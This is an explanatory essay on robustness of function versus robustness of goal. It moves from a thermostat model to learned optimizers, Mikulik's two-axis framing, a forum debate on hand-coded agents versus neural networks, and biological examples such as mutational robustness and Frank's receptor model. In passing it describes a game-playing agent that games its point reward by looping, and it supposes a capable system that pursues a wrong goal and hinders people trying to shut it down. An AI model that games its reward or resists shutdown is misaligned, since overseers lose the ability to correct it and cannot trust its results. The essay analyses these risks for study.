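# Robustness in function and robustness in specification

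## What can "robust" mean?

A system is robust if it tends to keep some property when the system or its environment changes. Engineers speak of robust computer networks, biologists of organisms robust to mutation, and computer scientists of programs robust to strange inputs. For a system with a purpose, the word has two meanings, and a household thermostat illustrates the difference.

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Suppose the heater burns out. The room goes cold whatever the dial reads, because the system can no longer hold any temperature. This is a failure of function. Now suppose the heater works but a knock has moved the dial to 26, so the room settles at 26 °C. This is a failure of specification, which is the system's stated or intended goal. Checking only whether the room is at 20 °C would not distinguish the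 two failures. The dead heater uses no fuel, while the working one will hold the wrong temperature all winter, even during frost or with the windows open.

Robustness in function is a system's tendency to stay competent at some aim after a disturbance. Robustness in specification is the tendency of a system that is still competent to keep its original aim. The forum post *The paradox of robustness* claimed that the two can diverge, and testing that claim requires a more precise definition of "robust" than the everyday one.

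### Property, perturbation and measure

In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define robustness as a specified property of a specified system staying invariant under a specified set of perturbations. A perturbation is any change imposed on a system, whether to its parts, to its surroundings, or through repeated copying and learning. Alderson and Doyle argue that unless the property, system and perturbations are specified, calling a whole system robust can only mean that it handles its trade-offs well.

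Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two flight computers in case one failed. On the first flight, a software fault crashed the primary computer shortly after launch. The backup had crashed moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. (The faulty code was left over from the Ariane 4 and had no use in that phase of the flight.) The second computer made the rocket robust to hardware faults such as a burnt-out circuit, but not to a software error that both computers shared.

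The first blank is the property that should be robust. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call this "robustness of what", as distinct from "robustness to what". They examine the European Union's AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but gives no metrics or thresholds. In their examples, a filter that selects videos for children should above all let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless videos, while a shoplifting detector may raise false alarms as long as it catches most thieves. If a disturbance made the video filter block more of everything, its overall accuracy might well fall, but it would still keep out harmful videos, which is what parents care about.

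For the thermostat, "the room holds some steady temperature" and "the room holds 20 °C" are different properties. The second can fail while the first remains true, and the distinction between function and specification requires only that.

The second blank is the set of perturbations, and the right choice again depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization* that deliberate attacks on a model's input matter a great deal for a self-driving car but hardly at all for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

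That leaves measurement, which involves two rulers that are easy to mix up. One measures how far the property has moved. Freiesleben and Grote build it into their definition, which has four terms: a target T that should stay stable, a modifier M that someone changes, a domain D of changes to consider, and a tolerance α. The target is robust if

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d is a distance and "do" signals that M has been set to the value m by intervention, as in an experiment. Take T as the room's temperature, M as the temperature outdoors, D as everything from −10 to 15 °C, and α as one degree. The thermostat is then robust if no weather in that range moves the room by more than one degree. How large α may be depends on the stakes: Freiesleben and Grote would allow a model that supports clinical decisions much less slack than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic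 publishers.

The perturbation itself also has to be measured. People usually ask that a system withstand *small* changes, but *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the results of a robustness analysis depend strictly on how "small" and "perturbation" are defined, and that "small" needs a metric. An example from image recognition shows why. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows two pictures of a sloth that differ by at most 0.0078 in any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and no human viewer would notice. The classifier labelled the first picture a three-toed sloth and the second a race car, each with more than 99% confidence. The change was tiny in every pixel, but someone had calculated it to cross the classifier's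 boundary between the two labels, so random noise of the same size would be a very different test.

Programs raise the same difficulty. As a commenter on the forum post objected, the apparent size of an edit depends on the language the program is written in. It is therefore safer to compare the robustness of two systems than to call either one robust outright. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) treats robustness as relative, so that one system is more or less robust than another, and the comparison is fair only if both face the same perturbations and are judged by the same measures.

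### Changed parts, new surroundings, slow drift

Even a good measure of a perturbation's size may not allow comparisons between different kinds of perturbation. Jen, in *Stable or robust*, argues that robustness involves perturbations that differ in kind from those of stability theory, the mathematical study of how a system behaves after it is nudged away from its resting state. It isn't obvious, for example, whether moving a thermostat into a greenhouse is a bigger change than replacing its sensor. It helps to sort perturbations into classes first and then compare sizes within each class.

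One class is a change to the parts that make up a system, such as a corroded wire or a typing error in a line of code. A mutation is a small random change to a part, such as a DNA letter, a line of code or one of the numbers inside a neural network.

In another class, the parts stay the same but the surroundings differ. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. It did as well as certified ophthalmologists during training, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the clinics were poorly lit. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations that a system's training or design covered and those in which it is used.

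A system that is protected against changes in its parts may not be protected against changes in its surroundings. Alderson and Doyle note that spare components help when components are unreliable, but not against the external environment. A spare heater can replace a burnt-out one, but it does not help when someone puts a lamp next to the sensor.

The remaining class is slow drift through copying or learning, where no single step looks like a disturbance. Suppose an installer replaces the thermostat every few years and copies the old setting by eye. Each copy has a 99% chance of being exact, and every new unit works. After 100 replacements, the chance that every copy was exact is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, even though a test of any single replacement would have shown excellent results.

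Learning can produce the same effect. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that estimated the risk of default on loans. It treated demographic groups fairly at first, but after a few months the more privileged applicants had learned to game it, and marginalized groups were paying higher interest rates. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but applicants will then respond to the retrained model, and the cycle repeats. Tamponi and colleagues report that the AI Act requires systems that go on learning after release to include measures against biased outputs caused by feedback loops. People also drift, and the forum post's author remarked in the discussion that humans do not pursue the goals they set themselves ten years ago.

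The classes partly overlap, and a defence in one can create a weakness in another. *Algorithmic Robustness* distinguishes between systems that ignore a change, systems that switch between fixed strategies, and systems that learn new ones. A thermostat that learns its household's habits may cope better with a new house than one with a fixed dial, but its set point can also drift.

### Two probabilities and three outcomes

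With a perturbation and a measure in hand, the two kinds of robustness become two numbers.

- F is the probability that the system is still competent at some aim after the perturbation.
- S is the probability that this aim is the original one, *given* that the system is still competent.

The condition in S excludes a burnt-out thermostat whose dial still reads 20, because such a thermostat has not "kept its aim" in any useful sense.

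The system is competent afterwards with probability F and, if competent, has kept its aim with probability S. This gives three possible outcomes: it is not competent, with probability 1 − F; it is competent and has kept its aim, with probability F × S; or it is competent and has lost its aim, with probability F × (1 − S). These probabilities add up to one: FS + F(1 − S) + (1 − F) = 1. In the third case, the system fails by competently pursuing the wrong aim.

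Suppose a manufacturer sets 1,000 thermostats to 20 °C and drops each one onto the floor. Afterwards, 900 can still hold a steady temperature, and 720 of those hold 20 °C. So F is 900/1,000 = 0.90, and S is 720/900 = 0.80. The table compares this model, A, with a hypothetical model, B, that breaks more often but has a stiffer dial.

| Outcome after the drop | Formula | Model A (F = 0.90, S = 0.80) | Model B (F = 0.75, S = 0.96) |
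|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | FS | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Broken | 1 − F | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Competent pursuit of the wrong aim | F(1 − S) | 0.18 | 0.03 |

A test that checked only whether the room was at 20 °C would score the two models as equals. But 18% of A's units go into service at the wrong temperature, compared with 3% of B's. Which thermostat is better depends on how much harm the wrong temperature does. In a living room, it affects the fuel bill and causes some discomfort, and most people would probably choose A. In an incubator, where a dead unit sets off an alarm and a shifted one does not, B looks much better. The formula also shows that raising F while S is fixed below one increases the wrong-aim share.

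These numbers are less solid than they look, partly because they depend on what counts as "some aim". If never heating counted, a heater stuck in the off position would achieve its aim perfectly, and by the same reasoning F would be 1 for every system. For the thermostat, a sensible choice is to count only holding a steady temperature between 5 and 30 °C. For a more complicated system, the choice is a matter of judgement, and different choices will give different values of F and S.

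The definitions here judge a system's aim by its behaviour. If the thermostat's sensor reads three degrees low, the room stays at 23 when the dial is set to 20. By these definitions the thermostat is competently holding the wrong temperature, although someone who took the aim from the dial would say that a part had failed.

S can also mislead because it describes only the units that survive. If the units with loose dials are also the flimsiest, a harder drop will smash most of them, and S will rise among the rest even though no dial has become stiffer.

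Finally, F and S are averages over the perturbations the tester draws, so F can be close to one under random draws and close to zero under chosen ones. Kohli and colleagues studied agents that, on average, navigated mazes as well as humans did. Random sampling almost never found a maze where the agents had a high probability of failure. A deliberate search did find such mazes, and they stayed hard for the agents even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

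### Where an AI system holds its aim

A thermostat's aim is the temperature set on its dial, but an AI system's aim may be harder to find, and where to look depends on how people built the system.

Some agents have an explicit utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent tries to make this number as high as possible. A utility function for the thermostat could be minus the gap between the room's temperature and 20 °C, so that 20 °C scores zero and every other temperature scores less.

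A neural network usually has nothing so easy to point to. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe training as gradually tweaking these numbers to minimize an objective function, a formula whose value is large when the model performs badly and small when it performs well. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller set of examples. In the scheme above, it is a perturbation through learning, though it works by changing the parts.

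Training may also produce a learned optimizer (called a "mesa-optimizer" in the literature), a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Its goal may differ from the one in the objective function, because training selects for good results on the training examples and more than one goal can produce those results.

### Kept, or right in the first place

Robustness in specification means that an aim survives, whether or not it was a good aim. If the installer set the dial to 26 when the household had asked for 20, a thermostat with perfect robustness in specification will keep 26 as its target forever.

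Rudner and Toner separate the stages at which such an error can enter. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the proxy the designer writes down, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes slowness. The revealed specification is what the system turns out to do. In one of their examples, a boat in a racing video game was rewarded for points. It learned to loop in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because looping earned more points than finishing the race. Suppose someone repainted the harbour and the boat went on looping. Its behaviour would be robust as measured by points, but greater robustness would not fix the error, which arose between the ideal and design specifications before any perturbation took place.

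New surroundings blur this distinction. Suppose a thermostat in the hall has kept the living room at 20 °C for years because the door between the two was always open. When someone shuts the door, the hall stays at 20 °C and the living room falls to 14 °C. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed, and one could say that its aim was always to heat the hall. But the household meant it to heat the living room, and it did so until the door was shut. The thermostat is competently pursuing the wrong aim if judged against the intended goal, but it is intact if judged against the temperature at its sensor. A figure for S means little unless whoever reports it says which of the two they took as the original.

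## What is the paradox, and where does it come from?

The thermostat behind the closed door kept working but no longer did what the household wanted. AI researchers worry about the same failure in trained systems, and *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) offers a simple way to picture it. Mikulik developed the idea with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger while they were writing a longer report, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The idea didn't fit naturally there, so he published it as a short note in August 2019.

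### Two axes instead of one

Training selects a learned optimizer for its results on the training objective, so one can expect it to perform competently on that objective in the situations that training covered. Mikulik distinguishes two ways it can fail in new situations. It may break, or it may competently achieve an objective that differs from the one its designers trained it on.

Suppose a robot learns to clear litter in a park where all the litter is white paper. In a second park, covered in snow, it might fall over and lie there, or it might walk perfectly well and shovel snow into the bins. It collects no litter in either case, so a single score for robustness (the gap between performance in familiar and in new situations) is the same for both. Mikulik considers the second failure, where the robot still acts competently, more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable system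 might hinder people who tried to shut it down. He matches the two failures to what Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had called benign and malign failures.

Mikulik proposed replacing the single score with two axes, "capabilities" and "alignment". They correspond roughly to robustness in function and robustness in specification, with two differences. Mikulik considers only new situations, not damage to a system's parts or slow drift. Also, in his second failure, the system need not have lost an aim. The litter robot, for example, may have been pursuing white things from the start, which nobody could have noticed in the first park.

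With two axes, more robustness is not always good. Mikulik argues that robust capabilities are good only insofar as robust alignment matches them, and that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competence at the wrong objective. He gives no formula, but the probabilities F and S from the thermostat example make the condition exact. Let an intact system be worth g, let a system that competently pursues the wrong aim do harm h, and count a broken one as zero. The expected value is then

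FSg − F(1 − S)h = F × [Sg − (1 − S)h].

Raising F helps only if the bracket is positive, that is, if S exceeds h/(g + h). For thermostat A, with S = 0.80, greater robustness in function is worth having as long as a wrong temperature does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. For thermostat B, with S = 0.96, the limit is 24 times. This result depends heavily on counting a broken system as zero, which suits a thermostat in a mild climate but not a car that breaks down at speed. The more harm a breakdown does, the stronger the case for raising F.

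Mikulik admits a weakness in the picture. The single score has a clear metric, whereas he saw no obvious way yet to ground the two axes in measurable quantities, and he recommended them as an intuitive framing. (One reader sketched a way to measure capabilities separately.)

### Is every failure a failure of aim?

Other readers of *2-D Robustness* doubted that the axes were separate. One asked for an example of a failure of capability that was not also a failure of objective. Someone offered an image classifier that mislabels a picture, since a classifier doesn't search for ways to reach a goal. But almost any mistake can be redescribed as a failure of objective. One could say, for instance, that the classifier's objective was to label pandas accurately, and that this objective failed to carry over to the new picture.

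A robot that plans by searching makes a better example. Many planners start with a rough path and improve it in small steps, and they do badly when the starting path is poor. Such a robot might be programmed to minimize its distance to a door, with a U-shaped wall in the way. The robot drives into the U and stops, because every small move from there takes it further from the door. Its reward function, the formula that scores its results, is still exactly as the designer wrote it. But an observer who assumed the robot planned perfectly would conclude from its behaviour that its goal was to stand inside the U.

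The commenter who brought up planning robots conceded that there seems to be no very principled way to divide an imperfect agent's behaviour into abilities and preferences. In practice, though, people have more evidence than the behaviour alone. They can read this robot's reward function, and can often test a trained network by fine-tuning it or rewording its instructions to see whether an ability that seemed absent appears.

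The same commenter argued for keeping the axes separate despite the difficulty, because failures of capability might disappear as models grow, while failures of alignment might get worse. Researchers deciding what to work on therefore need to know which kind they are looking at.

The two-axis view lasted. Posts on the same forums still linked to Mikulik's note in October 2024, and LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Robustness*, last edited in 2022, defines robustness as an agent's ability to maintain both its goal and its capabilities in different environments or on different data. Like the note, the entry covers changes in the agent's surroundings but not changes to the agent itself.

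### The forum post and its three cases

The forum post *The paradox of robustness* starts from the same division but goes further, claiming that the two kinds of robustness can work against each other. Frank (2007) had already used the phrase for a different problem in *Maladaptation and the paradox of robustness in evolution*. He modelled organisms with two traits, one that performs a useful task and one that buffers performance against disturbances such as damage or noise. Both traits concern how well the organism performs, so Frank's paradox falls entirely within robustness in function, whereas the forum post's paradox requires a goal that can be kept or lost.

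DNA was the post's example of robust function without a robust aim: it tolerates small random changes, but it does not hold living things to a fixed goal. A hand-coded agent was supposed to show the opposite pattern. This agent works out the consequences of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected value, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Changing a single line of its code would almost certainly break it, the author argued, but its values would never drift. (One reader asked what the utility function was made of, if not code.)

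The remaining case was a neural network trained on the environments it would operate in. The author expected it to perform extremely well and to cope with changes in its environment, but called it brittle because its pursuit of goals was not based on explicit principles.

| Case | What changes | Function, according to the post | Specification, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Letters of the sequence | Mostly survives | Can drift |
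| Hand-coded agent | One line of code | Almost certainly breaks | Never drifts |
| Neural network | The environment | Holds up well | Rests on no explicit principles |

The "What changes" column shows a problem for the argument, because the hand-coded agent undergoes an edit to its program while the network is moved to new surroundings. A fair comparison would apply the same perturbation to both. The last cell has a different problem. The network's lack of explicit principles is a fact about how it is built, which would be true even if nothing ever disturbed it, and is separate from whether its aim survives a disturbance.

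Readers asked the author what "brittle" meant, since humans also lack explicit principles of this sort. The author answered with the one-number definition, which measures how well a system does outside the situations it was trained for. The author said many humans are brittle by that standard because they do badly at inclusive fitness, which is roughly success at passing on the genes they share with their relatives. But this answer gives up the distinction the post depended on, because a system rated on a single scale can't be robust in one way and brittle in another. The commenter added that even by this definition the network in the example wouldn't be brittle, because the author had stipulated that it was trained on the environments it would encounter.

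The author and the commenter also disagreed about how hand-coded systems handle new situations. The author held that logical systems behave predictably outside familiar conditions but cannot always adapt to sudden changes. The commenter thought they fail because their designers assume something false or overlook an unusual case, and there are too many unusual cases to cover. For example, a program that solves mazes by following a wall can circle forever in a maze with a loop. The program has no beliefs about mazes, so the failure comes from its designer not allowing for a loop.

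The post's author also argued that if current training methods are to produce general intelligence, the result must look something like a learned optimizer, and it will then have the problems of older, logical AI. The commenter pointed out that this reverses the usual worry. People fear that a learned optimizer will stay competent and pursue the wrong goal, whereas the post had described logical AI as keeping its goal and losing its competence. The author replied that a learned optimizer would reason logically and could therefore make a false assumption about its environment, but accepted that this was not the main concern about such systems.

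### Three things the paradox could mean

The post's central claim was that at least some systems face a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, where any change that raises one must lower the other. A weaker claim is that work on one kind cannot be relied on to improve the other. An even weaker claim is only that the two kinds differ, meaning that a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

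A single example is enough to show that the two kinds of robustness differ, and thermostat A is one, since it survives 90% of drops but keeps its setting in only 80% of those cases. To show that gains in one kind don't carry over to the other, someone has to alter a system and measure both before and after. Suppose the manufacturer pads A's casing, which raises F from 0.90 to 0.95 but leaves S at 0.80 because the dial is as loose as before. The share of units that survive with the right setting rises from 72% to 76%, and the share that survive with the wrong one also rises, from 18% to 19%.

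A trade-off is harder to establish, because someone would have to show that every available change that improves one kind of robustness harms the other. For the thermostat, a drop of glue under the dial would probably improve one without harming the other. A does better on function and B on specification, but comparing them doesn't show what altering either one would do. The post's three cases are comparisons of this sort, so even if its claims about DNA, hand-coded agents and neural networks are correct, they would establish only a difference.

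In the discussion, the author narrowed the post's main thesis to the claim that efforts to solve one type of robustness may not automatically carry over to the other. This is a useful warning to anyone who assumes that a more reliable system is also better behaved, but it is hardly a paradox. A commenter observed that changes aimed at one property often leave another to chance. The author agreed that the readers' confusion was warranted and regretted not having shown the post to others first. After a further exchange, the author wrote that their thoughts were too confused to continue explaining, and added a note to the post saying so.

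### Does tolerance depend on the notation?

The discussion ended with an exchange about what it means to change one line of code. The commenter first asked whether a single bad line would break any computer program. Since every AI system is a computer program, this argument would imply that no AI could be robust in function, which seemed too strong a conclusion.

The author replied that the post was about the fragility of the parts people normally use to describe a system, not of the material it runs on. People describe a neural network in terms of its weights and its computational graph (the plan of which operation feeds into which), and these tolerate slight modifications. They describe A* search in terms of lines of code that each do something, and these generally do not. A* is a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map. It keeps a list of partial routes, adds to the length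 of each an estimate of the distance still to go, and extends the route with the smallest total until one reaches the destination.

The commenter replied that this came from the choice of programming language, not the algorithm. A programmer could in theory write A* by hand into the weights of a neural network, which would make it robust, or write out a trained network in Python, with one line for every arithmetic operation, after which it would no longer be robust. Neither change would affect what the system computed. The post's "small" changes were small only by a distance that the programming language defined, and the commenter wanted a distance between algorithms that was the same in every language.

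A single step of a program is enough to test this. Suppose a search must check that two conditions are both true. In Python the programmer writes "a and b", and changing "and" to "or" gives the wrong answer in two of the four possible cases. In a network, one unit can do the same job. It multiplies each input, which is 0 or 1, by a weight of 1, adds the results, and switches on if the total is above 1.5. The first weight can be changed to any value between 0.5 and 1.5 without affecting the answers. So far this supports the commenter, because the step has become tolerant of small changes with the same logic, just by using weights that can be adjusted gradually instead of the word "and".

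But if the first weight falls to zero, the total never exceeds 1, the unit never switches on, and the step is as broken as it was in Python. Writing A* into weights protects it against small changes to the weights, but not against the loss of one. Translating a trained network into Python is also less damaging than the commenter suggested. If a unit in the network adds up 1,000 inputs of equal size, removing one lowers the total by 0.1%. Deleting the line that adds that input in the Python version has the same effect, although a misspelt variable name would probably crash the whole program. Some of a network's tolerance comes from spreading the work over many parts, and the Python version keeps that tolerance.

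So the objection defeats the post's contrast between a changed line and a changed weight, but it does not show that tolerance is only a matter of notation. The author's reply about levels of description is weaker. It describes a habit accurately, but if habit determines how robust a machine is, two engineers who describe the same machine differently will disagree about its robustness, and neither will be wrong. The habit is also not very firm, since the one-sentence description of A* above could be reworded in many ways without harming the method.

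A better defence would appeal to the changes each system undergoes in practice. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, and would still change numbers rather than spelling if someone wrote the network out in Python. Programmers change lines of code, though seldom at random, and they usually test the result. This gives a reason to prefer one set of parts over another, but it supports only a narrower claim about how well a system is likely to withstand the changes it undergoes in practice. It doesn't establish whether A* is a more fragile algorithm than a neural network.

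The commenter's alternative needs a distance between algorithms, and nobody in the discussion supplied one. The obvious candidate, calling two programs close if they give the same output for most inputs, would make every program robust by definition. A program broken by a typing error would count as far from the original, and any small change would leave the behaviour almost intact. A useful distance couldn't depend on the text alone or the behaviour alone, and it isn't clear what it would be.

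DNA is the easiest of the three cases in this respect. Copying errors change its letters whatever notation a biologist prefers.

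## What does DNA's tolerance of mutation protect?

The forum post was right that DNA tolerates small random changes on average, but the effects of individual mutations vary widely. Biologists judge a mutation by its effect on fitness, an organism's success at leaving surviving offspring, and call it neutral if fitness stays the same. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a simulation in which the effects of new mutations formed two clusters, one lethal and the other neutral or slightly harmful. Estimates for yeast and viruses show a similar pattern.

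### Why many mutations do little

A gene is a stretch of DNA whose letters (A, C, G and T) usually specify a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA, a similar molecule with U in place of T, and reads the copy three letters at a time. Each triplet, or codon, either specifies one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins or marks the end of the protein. Three of the 64 codons are stop codons, which leaves 61 for the 20 amino acids. Glycine, for example, has four codons that differ only in their third letter, so any change to that letter leaves the protein unchanged.

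Each of the 61 codons that code for an amino acid has three letters, and each letter can change into three others, so there are 549 possible single-letter changes. Of these, 134 give the same amino acid, 392 give a different one, and 23 end the protein early. If every change were equally likely and every codon equally common, about 24% of these mutations within a gene would leave its protein unchanged. Some of them would still affect fitness, because a new codon can change how fast the cell makes the protein. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, note that the genetic code tolerates mutations far better than one would expect by chance.

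Even when an amino acid does change, the protein may still work. Its function depends on the shape the chain folds into, and many substitutions leave that shape intact. How many depends on the rest of the chain. Wilke and Adami explain that if two amino acids at key positions attract each other strongly, the others can vary a good deal without spoiling the fold, but if the attraction is weak, they have to be exactly right. A mutation that strengthens the key attraction therefore makes the protein more tolerant of later mutations.

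If a protein fails completely, something else may do its job. The simplest backup is a duplicate of the gene. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) distinguishes duplicates from different parts whose functions overlap. For example, cells can break down glucose by two chains of reactions, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, and either can replace the other if necessary, though their overall effects are not identical. In Whitacre's simulations, genomes with pure duplicates and genomes with overlapping parts both withstood mutations. The duplicates left few new traits within reach, while the overlapping parts left many, even though the sum of the proteins' functions was the same in both.

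Because of these mechanisms, many different sequences can do the same job. These sequences form a neutral network, in which each link joins two sequences that are one mutation apart. A lineage can move along the network without any change in fitness. Whitacre describes a study of model circuits in which genes switch one another on and off. Many changes to the wiring had no effect on the circuit's output. After a series of such changes, a circuit could be almost as different from its starting point as a circuit picked at random.

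Populations also tend to collect in the more tolerant parts of a neutral network. Take three sequences in a row, A–B–C, where neighbours are one mutation apart, all three reproduce equally fast, and every other mutation is lethal. B has two neighbours that survive, while A and C have one each. Write this as a matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
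| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the long run, the population's shares are proportional to the matrix's leading eigenvector, the vector that the matrix enlarges most without changing the ratios between its entries. Here it is (1, √2, 1), so B makes up 41% of the population and A and C 29% each. B is more common, despite having no advantage in speed, because more of its mutated offspring survive and because both neighbours produce it by mutation.

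Rao and Leibler (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness*, found the same effect in a model with a 12 × 12 grid of types, where islands of fast-reproducing types were surrounded by slow ones. The population was about 10,000 times as likely to be in a broad square island as in a narrow strip. The model included no explicit selection for robustness.

### When slower genomes win

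Tolerance of mutation can even matter more than copying speed. Wilke and Adami compare two strains that copy themselves at the same speed and in which every mutation is either neutral or lethal. One mutation in ten is neutral in strain A, and one in five in strain B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of A's offspring survive, compared with 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of B's, so B grows almost 10% faster.

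If A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B, it easily outgrows B at this mutation rate. But if nearly every offspring carries a mutation, only about 10% of A's offspring and 20% of B's survive, and A's extra speed does not make up for its lower survival. B outgrows A when more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation.

Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this with computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. In all 12, the faster program won when the two competed at low mutation rates and lost when they competed at high ones.

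The researchers, several of whom worked at Caltech, explained the result with a landscape in which height stands for copying speed. The faster programs sat on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations slowed copying sharply. The slower ones sat on low, broad peaks, where a mutant usually copied about as fast as its parent. The researchers named the effect "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating this as the opposite of survival of the fittest, because tolerance of mutations is part of fitness.

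It is less clear that the effect matters for real organisms. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the original result. But in the original work, every contest between a given pair of programs had started from the same random list of priorities. When Comas and colleagues drew a new list for each contest, the average mutation rate at which the slower program took over rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 per genome per generation, and one pair showed no clear pattern. Their table lists rates between 0.8 and 1.1 for polio, influenza A and a virus of livestock, and 0.22 for HIV. If the programs are a fair guide, most real viruses mutate too slowly for the flattest to win. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* mentions that researchers have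 since extended the work to living viruses that infect bacteria.

What the digital organisms lost matters more to the forum post's argument than whether viruses lose it too. Wilke and Adami report that programs of fixed length usually became more tolerant of mutation but slower at copying themselves, partly by losing highly optimized functions. Speed and tolerance are both matters of robustness in function or plain performance. The programs had no stored goal to keep or lose, and nobody had set a target for their evolution.

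### Changes that stay hidden

A neutral mutation can matter later. *Rate of Adaptive Peak Shifts with Partial Genetic Robustness* (Kim, 2007) describes how otherwise harmful mutations can accumulate in a population as long as something suppresses their effects. Biologists call this hidden, or cryptic, genetic variation, and its effects can appear when the suppression weakens.

Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, is the best-known suppressor. *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) summarizes the biologist Susan Lindquist's work on it. With Hsp90's help, some protein variants that would otherwise misfold reach roughly the same working shape as the standard version, so selection does not remove them and they build up over generations.

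Lindquist and her colleague Suzanne Rutherford tested the idea in fruit flies. When they weakened Hsp90, by mutation or with a drug, some of the flies grew deformed eyes, wings or legs. The kind of deformity depended on the flies' ancestry, which suggested that the flies already carried the variants responsible. After the researchers bred from the deformed flies for several generations, the deformities appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90. Heat can also expose hidden variation, because it makes many proteins misfold at once and leaves less Hsp90 for each. Lindquist stressed that some of the exposed variants might be useful in a changed environment.

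Hidden changes can also make the suppressor impossible to remove. In some organisms, the cell edits its RNA before making a protein, turning certain Cs into Us. A G in the DNA gives a C in the RNA, and an A gives a U, so at an edited site both end up as U. Because either letter works, some sites drift from A to G over time. If the editing then stopped, those sites would leave a C in the RNA, which would often put the wrong amino acid in the protein and make it work less well. The organism now depends on the editing, even if the editing was of no use when it first arose. Frank describes this as a ratchet that makes genomes more complicated without necessarily making them better.

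### Frank's buffer and the receptor behind it

In these examples, the underlying parts drift because selection no longer acts on them. In Frank's 2007 model, selection can even favour a worse part once something else protects the whole.

The model concerns a receptor, a molecule on a cell that should send a signal when the right molecule binds to it and ignore the wrong ones. Right molecules fall off at rate 1 and wrong ones at the faster rate 1 + δ, so δ measures how well the receptor tells them apart. The cell also waits for a time τ before the signal goes out, and if the molecule falls off during the delay, there is no signal. A right molecule stays on long enough with probability e^(−τ) and a wrong one with probability e^(−(1+δ)τ). A longer delay therefore filters out errors, at the price of some correct signals. Frank combines these effects into a formula for fitness:

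w = e^(−cδ) × e^(−τ) × (1 − b e^(−(1+δ)τ)).

The first factor is the burden of a discriminating receptor, where c sets how steeply that burden rises. The second is the share of correct signals that get through. The third is what remains after the harm from false signals, where b represents how common and damaging wrong molecules are.

To find the best δ for a given delay, let x stand for b e^(−(1+δ)τ), the harm from false signals, and take logarithms:

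ln w = −cδ − τ + ln(1 − x).

A small increase in δ lowers ln w at the rate c and raises it at the rate τx/(1 − x). At the best δ the two are equal, which gives x = c/(c + τ). Putting the definition of x back in and solving for δ gives

best δ = (1/τ) × ln[b(c + τ)/c] − 1.

The table shows the results for c = 0.1 and b = 10.

| Delay τ | Best δ | Cost factor | Correct signals | Left after false signals | Fitness w |
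|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8.78 | 0.416 | 0.670 | 0.800 | 0.223 |
| 0.66 | 5.56 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.868 | 0.257 |
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 0.691 | 0.368 | 0.909 | 0.231 |
| 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.846 | 0.135 | 0.952 | 0.109 |

When the delay doubles from 1 to 2, the best δ falls to a little under half its former value. The longer delay does more of the filtering, so a receptor that burdens the cell heavily no longer brings enough benefit to make up for it. Fitness also falls by more than half because the cell now misses most of the correct signals, so selection would not favour such a long delay.

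Between 0.40 and 0.66, the best δ still falls, from 8.78 to 5.56, but fitness rises by about 15%. The cell loses some correct signals, but this loss is outweighed by the benefits of a receptor that uses fewer resources and of less harm from false signals. So a part can get worse while the whole gets better, which is Frank's paradox.

These two delays also fit the comparison behind Frank's term "maladaptation". When b = 1, the best delay is about 0.40 and the best δ is about 3.0. If wrong molecules become ten times as harmful, selection raises δ to 8.78 when the delay is fixed, but only to 5.56 when the delay can also evolve, in which case it lengthens to about 0.66. The receptor improves in both cases, though by less when the buffer helps. Frank calls this shortfall "maladaptation", which sounds harsher than the result. His example is glasses, which over many generations might worsen natural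 eyesight even as corrected eyesight improved.

We can use the same numbers to see why removing a buffer can be harmful. Suppose a lineage has adapted to the delay of 0.66 and a mutation then cuts the delay back to 0.40. With δ still at 5.56, fitness drops from 0.257 to about 0.106, less than half the 0.223 that a receptor adapted to the shorter delay would achieve.

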